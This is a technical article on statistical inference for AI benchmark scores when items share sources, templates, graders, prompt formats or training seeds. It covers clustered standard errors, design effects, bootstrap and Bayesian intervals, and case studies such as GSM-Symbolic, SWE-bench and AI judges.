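
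The method needs at least six clusters to be able to exclude any candidate value at the 5% level. With four clusters, there are only 16 patterns of signs, and reversing all the signs leaves the size of the ratio unchanged, so at least two of the 16 patterns, or 12.5%, are as extreme as the observed one.

Random signs also make the simulated totals symmetric, so the bootstrap ignores skewness. Gafarov and Ura (2026), in *Refined Cluster Robust Inference*, derive a critical value that takes it into account and requires no simulation. For an average over equal clusters, with the uncorrected standard error, their formula reduces to about

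$$1.96+\frac{3.35+2.12\,\gamma^2-0.14\,\kappa}{G},$$

where $\gamma$ is the estimated skewness of the cluster totals and $\kappa$ is their excess kurtosis (the amount by which the kurtosis exceeds 3, its value for a normal distribution). With 25 clusters and no skewness or excess kurtosis, it gives 2.09, close to the 2.11 that results from combining the t value with the factor $G/(G-1)$. With a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, as in an exponential distribution, it gives 2.40.

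Gafarov and Ura tested the method on four simulated designs with 10 to 200 clusters, running each 10,000 times. Tests using the normal critical value rejected true hypotheses too often in all four. In a design with almost no skewness, their critical value performed about as well as the wild bootstrap, even with ten clusters. In a design with skewed errors and a yes/no explanatory variable, it was more accurate than both the bootstrap and the t critical value with 25 or more clusters.

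They prove that the remaining error in coverage shrinks faster than $1/G$, but their conditions for this require continuously distributed data, which pass/fail grades are not. That may not matter much in practice, since their nearly symmetric design didn't meet a condition of this kind either. Even without such a condition, the refined value is still valid for large $G$ whenever the normal one is. Estimating skewness and kurtosis from ten or twenty totals is a more practical difficulty.

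### When large clusters keep appearing

All these corrections assume that no cluster dominates as the benchmark grows. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for this. They treat clusters as independent draws from one distribution, allow cluster sizes to vary widely, and describe the cluster totals by an index $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. If $\alpha$ is below 2, the probability that a total exceeds $t$ falls roughly like $t^{-\alpha}$, so slowly that the variance of the totals is infinite. The ratio of the error to the clustered standard error approaches a normal distribution if and only if $\alpha=2$.

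When scores lie between 0 and 1, only the sizes of the clusters can produce such totals. Suppose a benchmark collects bugs from software repositories, and the bugs in one repository are correlated. If repositories with at least $2n$ bugs are 2.8 times as rare as those with at least $n$, then $\alpha=1.5$. If they are more than four times as rare, the variance is finite and the condition holds. When $\alpha<2$, the largest repository contributes a substantial share of the total error no matter how many repositories the evaluator adds.

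In Chiang and colleagues' illustration, a nominal 95% interval covers the true value 94.7% of the time at $\alpha=1.75$, 91.3% at 1.5 and 75% at 1.25. The wild cluster bootstrap and the pairs cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, also fail. Chiang and colleagues examined 31 articles with clustered standard errors from two leading economics journals, and a statistical test rejected $\alpha=2$ in 24 of them, so the problem may well be common.

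They propose two remedies. The first keeps the score and its standard error but takes the critical values from many small random subsets of the clusters. The second weights each cluster by one divided by its size, which prevents large clusters from dominating. The second is simpler, but it changes the target from accuracy on a typical bug to average accuracy across repositories. These can differ considerably if large repositories have harder bugs. Discarding items at random from the largest clusters can cause the same kind of bias.

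### One large cluster

Better formulas cannot solve every problem of this kind. Kojevnikov and Song (2021), in *Some Impossibility Results for Inference With Cluster Dependence with Large Clusters*, prove that the variance of the average can be estimated consistently if and only if

$$\sum_c\left(\frac{n_c}{n}\right)^2\to0,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of items in cluster $c$. "Consistently" means that the estimate approaches the true value as the benchmark grows, whatever the dependence within clusters may be. If a single cluster keeps a fixed share of the items, no estimator can achieve this.

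The proof uses a very weak common influence. Suppose all 1,000 items are in one cluster and their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.001. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.001, or about 2, so an i.i.d. interval would have 83% coverage. The common influence shifts every score by the same amount, which has the same effect on the data as a slightly higher or lower expected score, so it cancels out of the deviations from the average. The variance of these deviations is 0.1% smaller than it would be for independent scores, but chance typically moves the sample variance by about 4.5%. The data therefore can't show whether the design effect is 1 or 2.

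Kojevnikov and Song extend the result to dependency graphs. Consistent estimation is impossible if, as the benchmark grows, a fixed share of its items are all joined to each other. It is possible if the squared maximum degree times the average degree, divided by $n$, approaches zero. Some graphs meet neither condition, such as a star, where one item is joined to all the others, which are independent of each other. A star's maximum degree is as large as possible, but the variance can still be estimated for normally distributed scores because one item has little effect on the average.

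Two large clusters are enough for a valid test of the mean if the average within each is close to normal. The evaluator treats the cluster averages as the observations and uses the t distribution, which accounts for the error that remains in the variance estimate however large the clusters are. With only two clusters the interval is very wide, because the 95% critical value is 12.7. For the ten languages of MGSM it is 2.26, and adding problems doesn't change that. Accounting for dependence within both problems and languages requires two-way clustering.

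### Are Bayesian intervals the only alternative?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that normal intervals are unsuitable for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true accuracies and, for each one, simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 benchmarks. They repeated the experiment five times with new random seeds and compared intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%.

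For independent items, much of the shortfall in coverage at 100 items, where it was 92.5%, comes from perfect and zero scores. The true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every number of correct answers from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The system therefore gets all or none of the answers right in 2 of every 101 simulated benchmarks, and in those runs the i.i.d. interval collapses to a point and always misses the true accuracy. In the other runs, its coverage was about 94.4%. A simple Bayesian interval and the Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions that doesn't collapse to a point, both performed well even on small benchmarks.

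In the clustered simulations, the system has an overall accuracy $\theta$, and each cluster has its own accuracy $\theta_t$, drawn from a beta distribution around it:

$$\theta_t\sim\text{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\bigr).$$

The intraclass correlation in this model is $1/(1+d)$. Bowyer and colleagues drew $d$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which makes the correlation 0.60 on average, so items in the same cluster are strongly dependent. On small benchmarks, neither the i.i.d. interval nor the clustered one had the right coverage. Among the methods they compared, only a Bayesian interval based on the clustered model had the right coverage at every size.

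To compute it, they draw 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the distributions above and weight each pair by the probability that it would produce the observed number of correct answers in every cluster. They then resample $\theta$ according to these weights and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. This takes at most a fifth of a second. For the four passages at the start, the method gives an interval from about 19% to 81%. Going 1.96 clustered standard errors on each side of the score gives 13% to 87%. With the factor $G/(G-1)$ and the t value for four clusters, the interval runs from below 0% to above 100%, so it rules out no possible score.

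The comparison favours the Bayesian method because the simulated data came from the same model that the method assumes, so a 95% Bayesian interval contains the true value 95% of the time on average by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the method with other distributions of $\theta$ and with fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%, and coverage stayed close to nominal. But in these tests, accuracy still varied across clusters according to a beta distribution. The tests don't cover other patterns, such as the easy group and hard group that real passages might fall into.

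They write that, to their knowledge, there are "no readily available frequentist methods" tailored to such clustered data. This claim is too broad, because the t value, CR2, the jackknife and the wild cluster bootstrap were all available, and MacKinnon and colleagues had published a practical guide to them in 2022. The clustered interval in the simulations used none of these methods. It multiplied the uncorrected standard error by 1.96, which gives too little coverage when there are few clusters, even if the cluster totals are exactly normal.

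How much the corrections would have helped depends on the true accuracy. In an example with ten equal clusters, the items within each cluster always pass or fail together. At a true accuracy of 50%, the factor $G/(G-1)$ and the t value raise coverage from 89% to 98%. Averaged over all accuracies from 0 to 1, as in the simulations, they raise it only from 77% to 79%. In 2 of every 11 of those runs, all ten clusters have the same result, so the estimated standard error is zero and no critical value can widen the interval. For clustered pass/fail items with an accuracy near 0% or 100%, Bowyer and colleagues are therefore right that the usual corrections aren't enough.

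## Do the intervals hold when items share templates, passages or repositories?

The i.i.d. interval is nearly right on some real benchmarks and far too narrow on others. In 2024, Miller compared clustered and i.i.d. standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the i.i.d. one on DROP, 1.88 times on MGSM, and 1.10 times on RACE-H, a set of reading questions from high-school English exams. If the clustered figures are right and the averages are close to normal, a nominal 95% i.i.d. interval covers the true score about 48% of the time on DROP, 70% on MGSM and 93% on RACE-H.

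These ratios compare two estimates from the same scores, so they don't show how often either interval contains its target. Measuring that requires drawing many small benchmarks from a pool of items large enough for its average to serve as the true value.

### A hundred problems from fewer and fewer templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tests this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns 100 school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. The pool had 250 templates at three levels of difficulty, with 20 variants of each. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, attempted every variant 64 times. Qiu then simulated evaluations of 100 problems with 16 attempts each, varying only the number of templates the problems came from and keeping the mix of difficulty the same. Each design was simulated with 1,000 sets of problems.

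| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of the i.i.d. interval | Coverage that the design effect implies | Coverage of a template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 95% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 86% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 68% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 52% | 85% |

The i.i.d. interval is about 13.5 points wide in every design, because individual problems vary just as much when they come from few templates. But the true spread of the score more than triples as the number of templates falls.

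The fourth column is a check of this against the theory. Qiu estimated an intraclass correlation of 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.66 for ten variants per template. The i.i.d. standard error is therefore too small by a factor of $\sqrt{7.66}=2.77$, and the interval extends only 1.96/2.77 = 0.71 true standard errors to each side. Under a normal distribution, such an interval has 52% coverage, and Qiu measured 51%.

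The formula is less accurate for 50 and 100 templates, but the normal approximation does not cause the error. With the measured standard deviations, a normal distribution implies coverages of 99%, 92%, 69% and 53%, within about two points of the measured values in every row. The i.i.d. interval fails here because its standard error is wrong, even though the average is approximately normal, as the central limit theorem predicts.

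The template bootstrap, which resamples whole templates, does much better, but with ten templates its intervals still contain the true score less often than they should. Four of the ten templates are at one difficulty level and three at each of the other two. If the bootstrap resamples within levels, it underestimates the variance by about 30% and has only seven degrees of freedom. For normally distributed template averages, this implies 85% coverage, which is what Qiu found. The usual small-sample corrections would make the interval 44% wider.

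### Sampling from a finite pool

With 100 templates, the i.i.d. interval covers the target too often. Qiu's target is the average over the pool, and this design uses a large share of the pool's templates, so less is left to chance than the i.i.d. formula assumes. Suppose an evaluator draws $t$ of $T$ sources without replacement, then $V$ of the $N$ items from each. At a single level of difficulty, the variance of the average is

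$$\left(1-\frac tT\right)\frac{\sigma_b^2}{t}+\left(1-\frac VN\right)\frac{\sigma_w^2}{tV}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{tV},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between sources, $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between items from the same source, and $\sigma_a^2$ comes from the luck of individual attempts. The factors in brackets are finite-pool corrections, which fall to zero when the evaluator uses the whole pool.

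Qiu tested whether this formula could predict the spread of a score before an evaluation. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated the variances from a pilot with 15 of the original 100 problems, checked the predictions on templates from the other 85, and repeated this for 20 random splits.

A second test used the public results of 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 Python repositories. Each simulated evaluation had 40 tasks. The variances came from ten randomly chosen systems, and the other 119 were used as a check. The table gives each design's standard deviation relative to a baseline of 100 templates for GSM-Symbolic and 40 random tasks for SWE-bench.

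| Design (sources × items) | Simple design effect | With finite-pool corrections | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 50 × 2 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 20 × 5 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench, 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench, 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench, 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench, 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

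The corrections matter on GSM-Symbolic because the baseline uses 40 of the 85 remaining templates at the easiest level and 30 of 40 at the hardest. This roughly halves the part of the baseline's variance that comes from differences between templates. These figures are medians, and on single splits the corrected prediction erred by between −13% and +16%.

Tasks from the same repository are much less alike than variants of a template, with a correlation of about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random still raises the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so they give about the same precision as 26 random tasks. Spreading the 40 tasks over eight repositories gives a slightly smaller standard deviation than choosing them at random. Only ten repositories have at least five tasks, so any two draws of eight include mostly the same repositories.

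Concentrating the tasks also biases the score. Qiu drew repositories with equal probability, but the target weights every task equally. This mismatch lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of the bias and reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every design.

An interval should include the finite-pool corrections when it is meant to predict a system's score on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from a sample of 40. An evaluator making a claim about Python repositories in general should leave them out, because the benchmark's 12 repositories are then themselves a small sample.

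### Borrowing the correlation from earlier results

Scores from very few sources aren't enough to estimate a benchmark's standard error. On SWE-bench, 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resamples repositories covered the target 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one. With two repositories, every resample gives the average of one, the average of the other, or the average of both. The interval therefore runs from one repository's average to the other's, and it contains the target only when the two averages lie on opposite sides of it, which happens about half the time. With one repository, the interval is a single point.

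Qiu instead estimates the correlation from other data and multiplies the width of the i.i.d. interval by the square root of the simple design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic designs and to 94% or 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository. The simple design effect is the right multiplier here because neither it nor the i.i.d. standard error includes a finite-pool correction. With ten templates, the i.i.d. standard error rises from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the true 9.2.

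On SWE-bench, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with six original problems produced prediction errors from −38% to +20%, so Qiu recommends at least 15 sources. The correlation also varies by system. It was mostly between 0.007 and 0.073 across the SWE-bench submissions, so a borrowed value suits a typical system better than an unusual one.

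The method worked less well for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. The widened interval covered the target 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Each pilot problem had exactly 16 attempts, so it gave only one yes/no result for pass@16, and the estimated correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.61 across splits. Qiu also suspects that the simple formula leaves out something that matters more for pass@16, but could not separate the two explanations.

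A correlation estimated for average accuracy can't replace the missing one, because the amount of information in a dataset depends on what the evaluator is estimating. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 clustered rows held as much information as about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and about 621 for the 95th percentile.

### Groups that are not sources

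The design effect can fit very well even when the groups in the formula aren't sources of dependence. Qiu shows this with MATH-500, whose 500 competition problems have no source labels but fall into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each simulated benchmark consisted of all the problems in 12 randomly chosen groups, the i.i.d. interval had 58% coverage. Treating the groups as clusters gave a correlation of 0.40 and raised coverage to 95%.

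The extra variance came from Qiu's decision to let the mix of subjects and levels change between simulated benchmarks, so it is not strong evidence that problems in the same group depend on each other. When every simulated benchmark had the same mix, the i.i.d. interval covered the target 99% of the time. The mix would also stay the same if someone built another version of the benchmark to the same plan. The formula only splits variance into parts between and within groups, so it fits any grouping that is related to difficulty.

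An evaluator should first decide what stays fixed across repetitions, such as the shares of algebra and geometry questions, and then look for clusters among the things that still vary. On SWE-bench, the median correlation within repositories drops from 0.034 to 0.012 after adjusting for task difficulty, so shared repositories would affect the intervals less if the benchmark's mix of difficulty were fixed.

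*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) clusters the questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by its 14 subjects. For the difference between two neighbouring models on the leaderboard, the median correlation within a subject was only 0.001. With about 859 questions per subject, even this small correlation gives a design effect of nearly 2, and for one pair of models the design effect was 31.5. The clustering matters for a claim about subjects outside the test, but it is unnecessary for a claim about the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, as it is for the ten languages of MGSM.

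Many benchmarks for AI agents have several levels of grouping. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 15 mobile apps. Each app has several task scenarios, each scenario can start from many configurations of data and screen layout, and an agent can attempt each configuration repeatedly. They report that intervals that treat tasks in the same app as independent can miss the true score more than half the time. A bootstrap that resamples only the attempts also gives intervals that are far too narrow, because it ignores differences between scenarios and between configurations. Their bootstrap resamples every level within each app, and in simulations it had better coverage than the usual methods. They don't resample the apps, because they chose them deliberately, so the interval applies only to performance on these 15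 apps. A claim about other apps would require resampling apps too.

Repeated answers to the same question also form a cluster. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), 14 systems each attempted 99 programming problems five times. Treating each system's 495 results as independent gave an interval too narrow by a factor of about 2 for a claim about similar problems. The correlation of 0.744 between attempts at the same problem predicts a factor of 1.99, and the measured median was 2.05. For a claim about these 99 problems only, the same interval was too wide by a factor of 1.96.

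### Benchmarks made by rewriting a few originals

Rewriting existing items is an easy way to make a benchmark larger, but it can make the results look much more precise than they are. *GSM-Symbolic* reported that 25 models consistently did worse on 5,000 variants than on the 100 original problems, and took this as evidence of weak reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) tested 20 of these models again, using a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty and computing significance by resampling whole templates 2,000 times. Only eight models showed a significant change, before any correction for testing 20 models.

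A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is unaffected, and a test with only 100 originals can miss a modest drop. Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. After they adjusted for this, half of the remaining significant results were no longer significant. Better standard errors would not have revealed this problem, because the larger numbers shift the average for every variant.

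*EU-Agent-Bench* measures how often AI agents use their tools in ways that break EU law while carrying out ordinary requests. Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 requests for it and used an AI model to produce nine variations of each, with different names, numbers and phrasing, which gives 600 requests in 60 clusters of ten. They report both i.i.d. and clustered intervals for seven models. For six of these, the clustered interval is 2.5 to 3.0 times as wide as the i.i.d. one. The largest possible ratio for equal clusters of ten is $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$. At the reported ratios, the 600 requests give only about as much precision as 65 to 100 independent ones. For the seventh model, the published table gives the same interval for both methods, probably by mistake.

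Clustering makes the ranking look less certain. Qwen3 8B acted legally 52.7% of the time and Kimi K2 45.4%. Their i.i.d. intervals don't overlap, but their clustered intervals overlap over most of their length. Overlap is only a rough guide, because both models received the same requests and a paired comparison would be more precise. The requests also come from just six scenarios, each with its own instructions and tools, so conclusions about agents in other settings rest on six clusters rather than 60.

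*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extreme published figure, an average intraclass correlation of 0.896. Its 5,180 questions, which ask for the right maintenance action, were generated from 118 expert rules for maintaining industrial equipment, about 44 per rule. The design effect is therefore about 40. The questions would then give about as much information as 130 independent ones, and the correct interval would be roughly six times as wide as the i.i.d. interval.

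Their other results suggest a smaller effect. Their intervals with the rule as the unit of analysis were only 3.2 times as wide, which corresponds to a design effect of about 10, a correlation near 0.2 and about 500 effective questions. The spread of accuracy across rules suggests a similar correlation. If the correlation between single questions were 0.9, at least 70% of the rules would need an accuracy below 10% or above 90%, but only 18.8% have one. The published 0.896 is probably the reliability of a rule's average over its 44 or so questions, which is much higher than the correlation between two questions.

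De Silva and colleagues' practical conclusion that the benchmark can't separate the top two models holds either way. Their test of the difference between the two, with rules as the units, gave a p-value of 0.51.

### Where clustering changes almost nothing

Items can share a source without changing the interval much. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. Clustering the votes by prompt left the standard errors unchanged, with a median ratio of 1.000. People rarely submit the same prompt twice, so nearly every cluster contains a single vote.

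The benchmark *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) has larger clusters. It tested whether 25 AI models that grade other models' answers give the same verdict when the instruction is reworded. Its 880 items come from 335 source records. For example, 250 questions about relevance come from 50 search topics. The effects ranged from 0.038 to 0.179. Resampling the records instead of the items widened no interval by more than 0.002 and changed no conclusion.

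The likely reason is that the study measures, for each item, the difference between a judge's agreement across two wordings and its agreement when the wording stays the same. A hard topic can lower both rates, and subtracting one from the other then removes much of the topic's effect. The same is true when two models are compared on the same questions, although one model may still be especially good at certain topics, as the MMLU-Pro result shows.

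Grouping by developer did matter in this study. The 25 judges come from eight developers, one of which supplied seven. Bellibatlu and colleagues wanted to draw conclusions about judges in general, so they also clustered the judges by developer, which increased the standard errors by 37% to 63%. Without clustering, all four tasks showed an effect larger than the smallest one they considered meaningful, but with clustering only two did.

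### Why the effect varies so much

The table below shows how the width of the interval depends on both the number of items per source and the correlation between those items. For DROP, RACE-H, MGSM and the two benchmarks listed after them, the correlations are calculated from the published ratios, assuming all clusters are the same size. The effective number of items is the actual number divided by the design effect.

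| Benchmark | Items | Items per source | Correlation | How much wider the interval should be | Effective number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.10 times | 2,890 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 10 | 0.28 | 1.88 times | 710 |
| DROP | 9,622 | 16 | 0.54 | 3.05 times | 1,030 |
| *EU-Agent-Bench* | 600 | 10 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 65 to 100 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | 5,180 | 44 | 0.2 | 3.2 times | 500 |
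| GSM-Symbolic, 10 × 10 | 100 | 10 | 0.74 | 2.8 times | 13 |

DROP and RACE-H both have several questions about each passage, but DROP has five times as many and a much higher correlation. MGSM and *EU-Agent-Bench* have clusters of the same size and differ only in correlation. Part of that difference arises because each score in *EU-Agent-Bench* is an average over ten trials. Averaging removes most of the random variation between attempts and leaves mainly the difficulty shared by variations of the same request. Repeating each item more often therefore raises the intraclass correlation, even though it makes the average score more precise.

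### More sources or more variants?

For $G$ sources with $m$ items each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{G}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right].$$

Adding items per source shrinks only the second term, while adding sources shrinks both. The effective number of independent items therefore cannot exceed $G/\rho$, however large $m$ becomes. With ten templates and a correlation of 0.74, the limit is 13.5. Ten variants per template already give 13.1, so another hundred variants would add almost nothing. Spreading the original 100 problems over 20 templates would nearly double the effective number, to 25.

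More sources also make the standard error itself more reliable, because its accuracy depends on the number of clusters. An evaluator who can run only part of a large benchmark should therefore spread the sample over as many sources as possible. This especially matters when developers compare many versions of a model on a small subset. With ten GSM-Symbolic templates, the score has a standard deviation of 9.2 points, so two equally good versions tested on different subsets could easily differ by ten points.

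Building a new benchmark involves a trade-off, because writing a new template usually costs more than generating another variant. If a source costs $c_s$ and each item costs $c_i$, the variance for a given budget is smallest when

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_i}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

If a new source costs 20 times as much as another item from an existing source, the best number of variants per template is about three at the templates' correlation of 0.74. For the SWE-bench repositories, with a correlation of 0.037, the best number is about 23 tasks per repository. At a correlation of 0.74, GSM-Symbolic's 50 variants per template would be the best choice only if a new template cost about 7,000 times as much as another variant.

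## What if every item shares one grader, prompt format or training seed?

Adding templates or passages to a benchmark doesn't reduce the error from a global factor, meaning one that all of them share. If one AI model grades every answer, its leniency shifts the scores on a thousand templates as much as on ten. A shared prompt format can have the same effect, and so can a shared training seed if the claim is about a training method.

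### How a global factor changes the interval

The simplest model adds the same factor $F$ to every score:

$$X_i=\theta+F+e_i.$$

Here $\theta$ is the target and $e_i$ is the noise on item $i$, which is independent across items and has variance $\sigma^2$. Across the graders that the evaluator might have used, $F$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$. The variance of the average is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\tau^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

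Only the second term shrinks as the benchmark grows. Suppose a system's accuracy is 0.7, so $\sigma^2$ is about 0.21, and graders' offsets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, or two percentage points.

| Items | i.i.d. standard error (points) | True standard error (points) | Coverage of the i.i.d. interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.58 | 5.00 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 2.47 | 75% |
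| 5,000 | 0.65 | 2.10 | 45% |
| 50,000 | 0.20 | 2.01 | 16% |

The correlation between any two items is only 0.0019, but it applies to every pair. The two parts of the variance are equal at 525 items, and no matter how long the benchmark is, its score is no more precise than one from 525 independent items. Coverage gets worse as the evaluator adds items, because the interval keeps narrowing while the score stays about two points off.

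No theorem about local dependence applies here, because any two items share $F$. The dependency graph is therefore complete, and $D=n-1$. Janisch and Lehéricy's theorem, for example, requires $(D+1)/v$ to approach zero, where $v$ is the standard deviation of the total score. Here that ratio is one divided by the true standard error, so it approaches 50.

With many items, the error $\bar X-\theta$ is almost exactly $F$, so the average is close to normal only if the graders' offsets are. If half of all graders were two points too lenient and the other half two points too strict, scores would cluster around two values, and the i.i.d. interval would have 13% coverage at 5,000 items instead of 45%. *Central Limit Theorem with Exchangeable Summands and Mixtures of Stable Laws* (2012) treats the general case, in which reordering the items doesn't change their joint distribution. The limit can then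 be a mixture of distributions instead of a single normal one.

### Why one run cannot reveal the factor

The i.i.d., clustered and neighbourhood formulas all use only the deviations of the scores from their average. As in Kojevnikov and Song's example of a weak common influence, the global factor cancels from these deviations:

$$X_i-\bar X=(\theta+F+e_i)-(\theta+F+\bar e)=e_i-\bar e.$$

The estimated standard error is therefore the same whether the grader is lenient or strict. Resampling the items doesn't help, because every resample contains grades from the same grader. With pass/fail grades, leniency does change the spread of the scores a little, but only through the pass rate, which the evaluator already knows.

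More elaborate statistics have the same limitation. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers to include or omit each point, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing points and rejected almost none of the points that were present, which raised the average score by 0.46 out of ten. Yet a standard measure of internal consistency was nearly the same for the judge's verdicts (0.522) as for the correct ones (0.523). Zhu concludes that any statement about the judge requires either correct labels or data in which the judge or its prompt varies.

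### How much AI judges differ

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured judges' offsets by having 12 AI models grade the same 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. The judges' rankings of the essays did not reveal these offsets, since their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

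The standard deviation between judges was 64 points. Based on the study's other variances, the i.i.d. standard error of one judge's average over the 977 essays would be about 4.5 points. If the judges' offsets are roughly normal, an i.i.d. interval from one judge contains the average across such judges only about 11% of the time. The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may be too high or too low, but any such error would shift all the judges' offsets equally and leave their spread unchanged.

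On four sets of English essays, the 11 judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by at most 1%. A range over 11 judges is naturally wider than a gap between two people, but after adjusting for this, Sunkavalli still found that the standard deviation between judges was 8 to 15 times that between the trained raters.

Severity also changed with every model update in the study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. The smallest change, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, was 19 points. A difference between this year's benchmark score and last year's may therefore come from a change of grader.

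An additive offset is a simplification, because the offset on a benchmark can depend on how good the answers are. In two of the English sets, judges were relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth.

The judge's prompt is another global factor. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied the share of "yes" verdicts among the worked examples in the judge's prompt. A skew towards "yes" raised measured accuracy by 26.8 and 15.6 points on two video question-answering benchmarks. An equal skew towards "no" left the judge close to the human consensus. Such errors don't average out over many prompts, because they all go in the same direction. The paper recommends balancing the examples and averaging over at least four selections of them.

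### How much prompt formats matter

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, gave four models the same questions in five formats, such as plain text and JSON. Each model answered 200 questions in each of seven tasks, five times per format. The gap between a model's best and worst format, averaged over the tasks, was 76.3 points for Phi-4, 55.4 for Gemma-2-9B, 22.1 for Mistral-7B and 2.4 for Qwen-2.5-72B.

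The largest gaps came mostly from answers that the scoring program couldn't read. When asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually wrapped its answer in a code block, and the program could read only 2.8% of its responses. The limit of 24 tokens per response left little room for extra text. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) examines whether prompt sensitivity partly results from such scoring rules, using an AI judge to compare the meaning of each response with the correct answer.

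Qwen's gap of 2.4 points is more relevant to a carefully run evaluation. The range of five independent normal draws averages 2.33 standard deviations, so this gap corresponds to a $\tau$ of about one point, including some sampling noise. With 5,000 items and an accuracy of 0.7, a $\tau$ of one point lowers the coverage of the i.i.d. interval to about 71%.

These models are old by now, but newer ones are affected too. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by roughly 2%. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts. On one measure of text similarity, models scored 0.028 higher on average with the most specific prompt than with the most general one, while the best and worst models differed by 0.121. Individual models moved up to ten places in the ranking, but mainly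 in the middle, where scores were very close.

Treating the format as random requires deciding which formats the evaluator might reasonably have used. Messing allows only variants that keep the task, answer format and scoring method the same. By that standard, plain text and JSON are different tests, and most of the variation Mehta measured doesn't belong in $\tau$.

### How much training seeds matter

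A training seed affects the order of the training data and, usually, the model's starting weights. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only this seed. On a 1,000-item test, the three copies scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The usual margin of error for a test of this size was 3.4 points, so an i.i.d. interval would contain the average over training seeds only a little more than half the time. Every effect of data or training recipe they studied was smaller than the gap between seeds.

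Retraining changes answers to individual items at random, so not all variation between training runs comes from a global factor. But if the items changed independently, the standard deviation between runs could not exceed the i.i.d. standard error. In the Greek study, the standard deviation between runs was about 2.5 times the i.i.d. standard error, so many items must have improved or worsened together. Most of the drop in the weak run came from logic questions, where the model had largely stopped answering "true".

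Other recent measurements range from negligible to similarly large:

- *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), in which AI agents trained a model with 4 billion parameters, reports standard deviations over three seeds that were mostly between one and three points, with a maximum of 6.9.
- Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, three times each. Scores on MMLU-Pro differed by up to about 2.9 points between runs. If they used all 12,032 questions, the i.i.d. margin of error would be only 0.9 points or less.
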